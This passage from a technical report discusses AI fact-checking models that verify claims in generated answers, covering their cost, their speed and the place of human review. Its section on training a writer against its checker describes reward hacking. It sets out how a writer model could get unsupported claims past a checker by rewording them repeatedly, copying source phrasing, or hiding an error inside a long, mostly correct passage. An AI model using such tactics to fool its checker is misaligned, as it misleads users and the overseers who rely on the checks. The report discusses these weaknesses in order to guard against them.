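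Very small open models are cheap too. firish combined two checkers with fewer than 800 million weights each and tested them on RAGTruth. The pair had an F1 score of 0.706 at about $0.0004 per check, compared with 0.707 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at about $0.05. The developer tested Sonnet on only 300 answers, so the comparison is approximate. On text written from business records, Sonnet was clearly better than either small model.

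A developer can also send the expensive model only the claims a cheaper model is unsure about. When Do Rosario and Atef did this with Jev and Astra, the cost fell from $8.93 to $2.92 per 1,000 claims with no measurable loss of balanced accuracy. But the combination accepted 19% of unsupported claims, compared with 14% for Astra alone. Sending Astra the same share of claims at random worked about as well, so Jev's confidence didn't help much in choosing them.

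The delay depends mainly on whether the checks run at the same time. At the speeds in the RAGTruth table, 20 checks in a row would take about 6 seconds with Jev and 40 seconds with GPT-6 Sol. In parallel, they would take roughly as long as the slowest one, which is well under a second for Jev and a few seconds for GPT-6 Sol. Sending a draft back adds the time the writer needs to rewrite it and the time needed to check the new version.

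### Training a writer against its checker

A developer might use the watchdog's verdicts to train the writing model to make fewer unsupported claims. Seo and colleagues note that fact-checking models already serve this purpose. The writing model may then learn to make claims that the watchdog accepts but the source doesn't support.

A writer that may reword rejected claims can get an unsupported one past the checker through repeated attempts alone. If the checker accepts 20% of unsupported claims and each version has an independent chance, the probability that at least one of n versions passes is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. That is 20% after one attempt, 49% after three and 67% after five. In reality the versions resemble each other, so the probability rises more slowly. Training has a similar effect over millions of attempts, and it also makes the successful wordings more common.

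A writer might learn to raise its score by exploiting the known weaknesses of checkers, without following the source more closely. The checkers that Godbole and Jia tested were biased against paraphrase, so a writer could score higher by copying phrases from the source. A checker that reads whole summaries tends to overlook a single wrong detail, so a writer could get an error past it by including the error in a longer, mostly correct passage.

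There is little direct evidence that models learn to deceive the checker, because studies that train models to cite seldom test whether a better score comes from deception. Some of the citation rewards described earlier do show signs of the problem, since a model could raise its score through formatting or longer citations. Rewriting can also make answers worse without any training, as happened in GANDR when answers had to satisfy the Critic.

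However, the search model that Zhang and colleagues trained found more right answers when it was rewarded for evidence, which would be unlikely if it had only learned to get high scores from the judge. Testing the finished writer with a different checker gives limited protection, because checkers share many of their errors. Having people check a sample of claims is a better test.

### Where a person still decides

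When checkers are confident, they are usually right. GauntletScore's two cheaper models agreed with high confidence that 20% of its claims were supported, so it didn't call its most expensive model for these. The two models were correct on 98.7% of them. In the test by Do Rosario and Atef, Jev accepted 23% of unsupported claims overall, but only 2% among the third of claims on which it was most confident. A person could leave such claims to the watchdog and concentrate on the rest, which are the majority. Agreement is weaker evidence on difficult material, where Kohli's nine models were wrong 9% of the time even when unanimous.

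Some courts may not allow this division of labour. In September 2026, the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, proposed a rule that, according to Hobbs and Hinson, would require a human to verify the authorities, quotations and citations in every filing prepared with generative AI. In the medical device system, the assessor corrects whatever the program can't resolve. People also have to decide which documents belong in the store, which of two conflicting documents applies, and whether a missed error is worse than a false alarm.

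Human review costs far more than the computing. The researchers who examined disputed labels for Seo and colleagues needed about four minutes per claim. At that speed, checking all 20 claims in the example would take 80 minutes, and checking only the 3.4 flagged ones would take about 14. The disputed claims were unusually difficult, so ordinary ones should take less time. A reviewer who checks only flagged claims will miss the 0.4 unsupported claims that pass, and can't estimate how many there are without also checking a random sample of the claims the watchdog approved.
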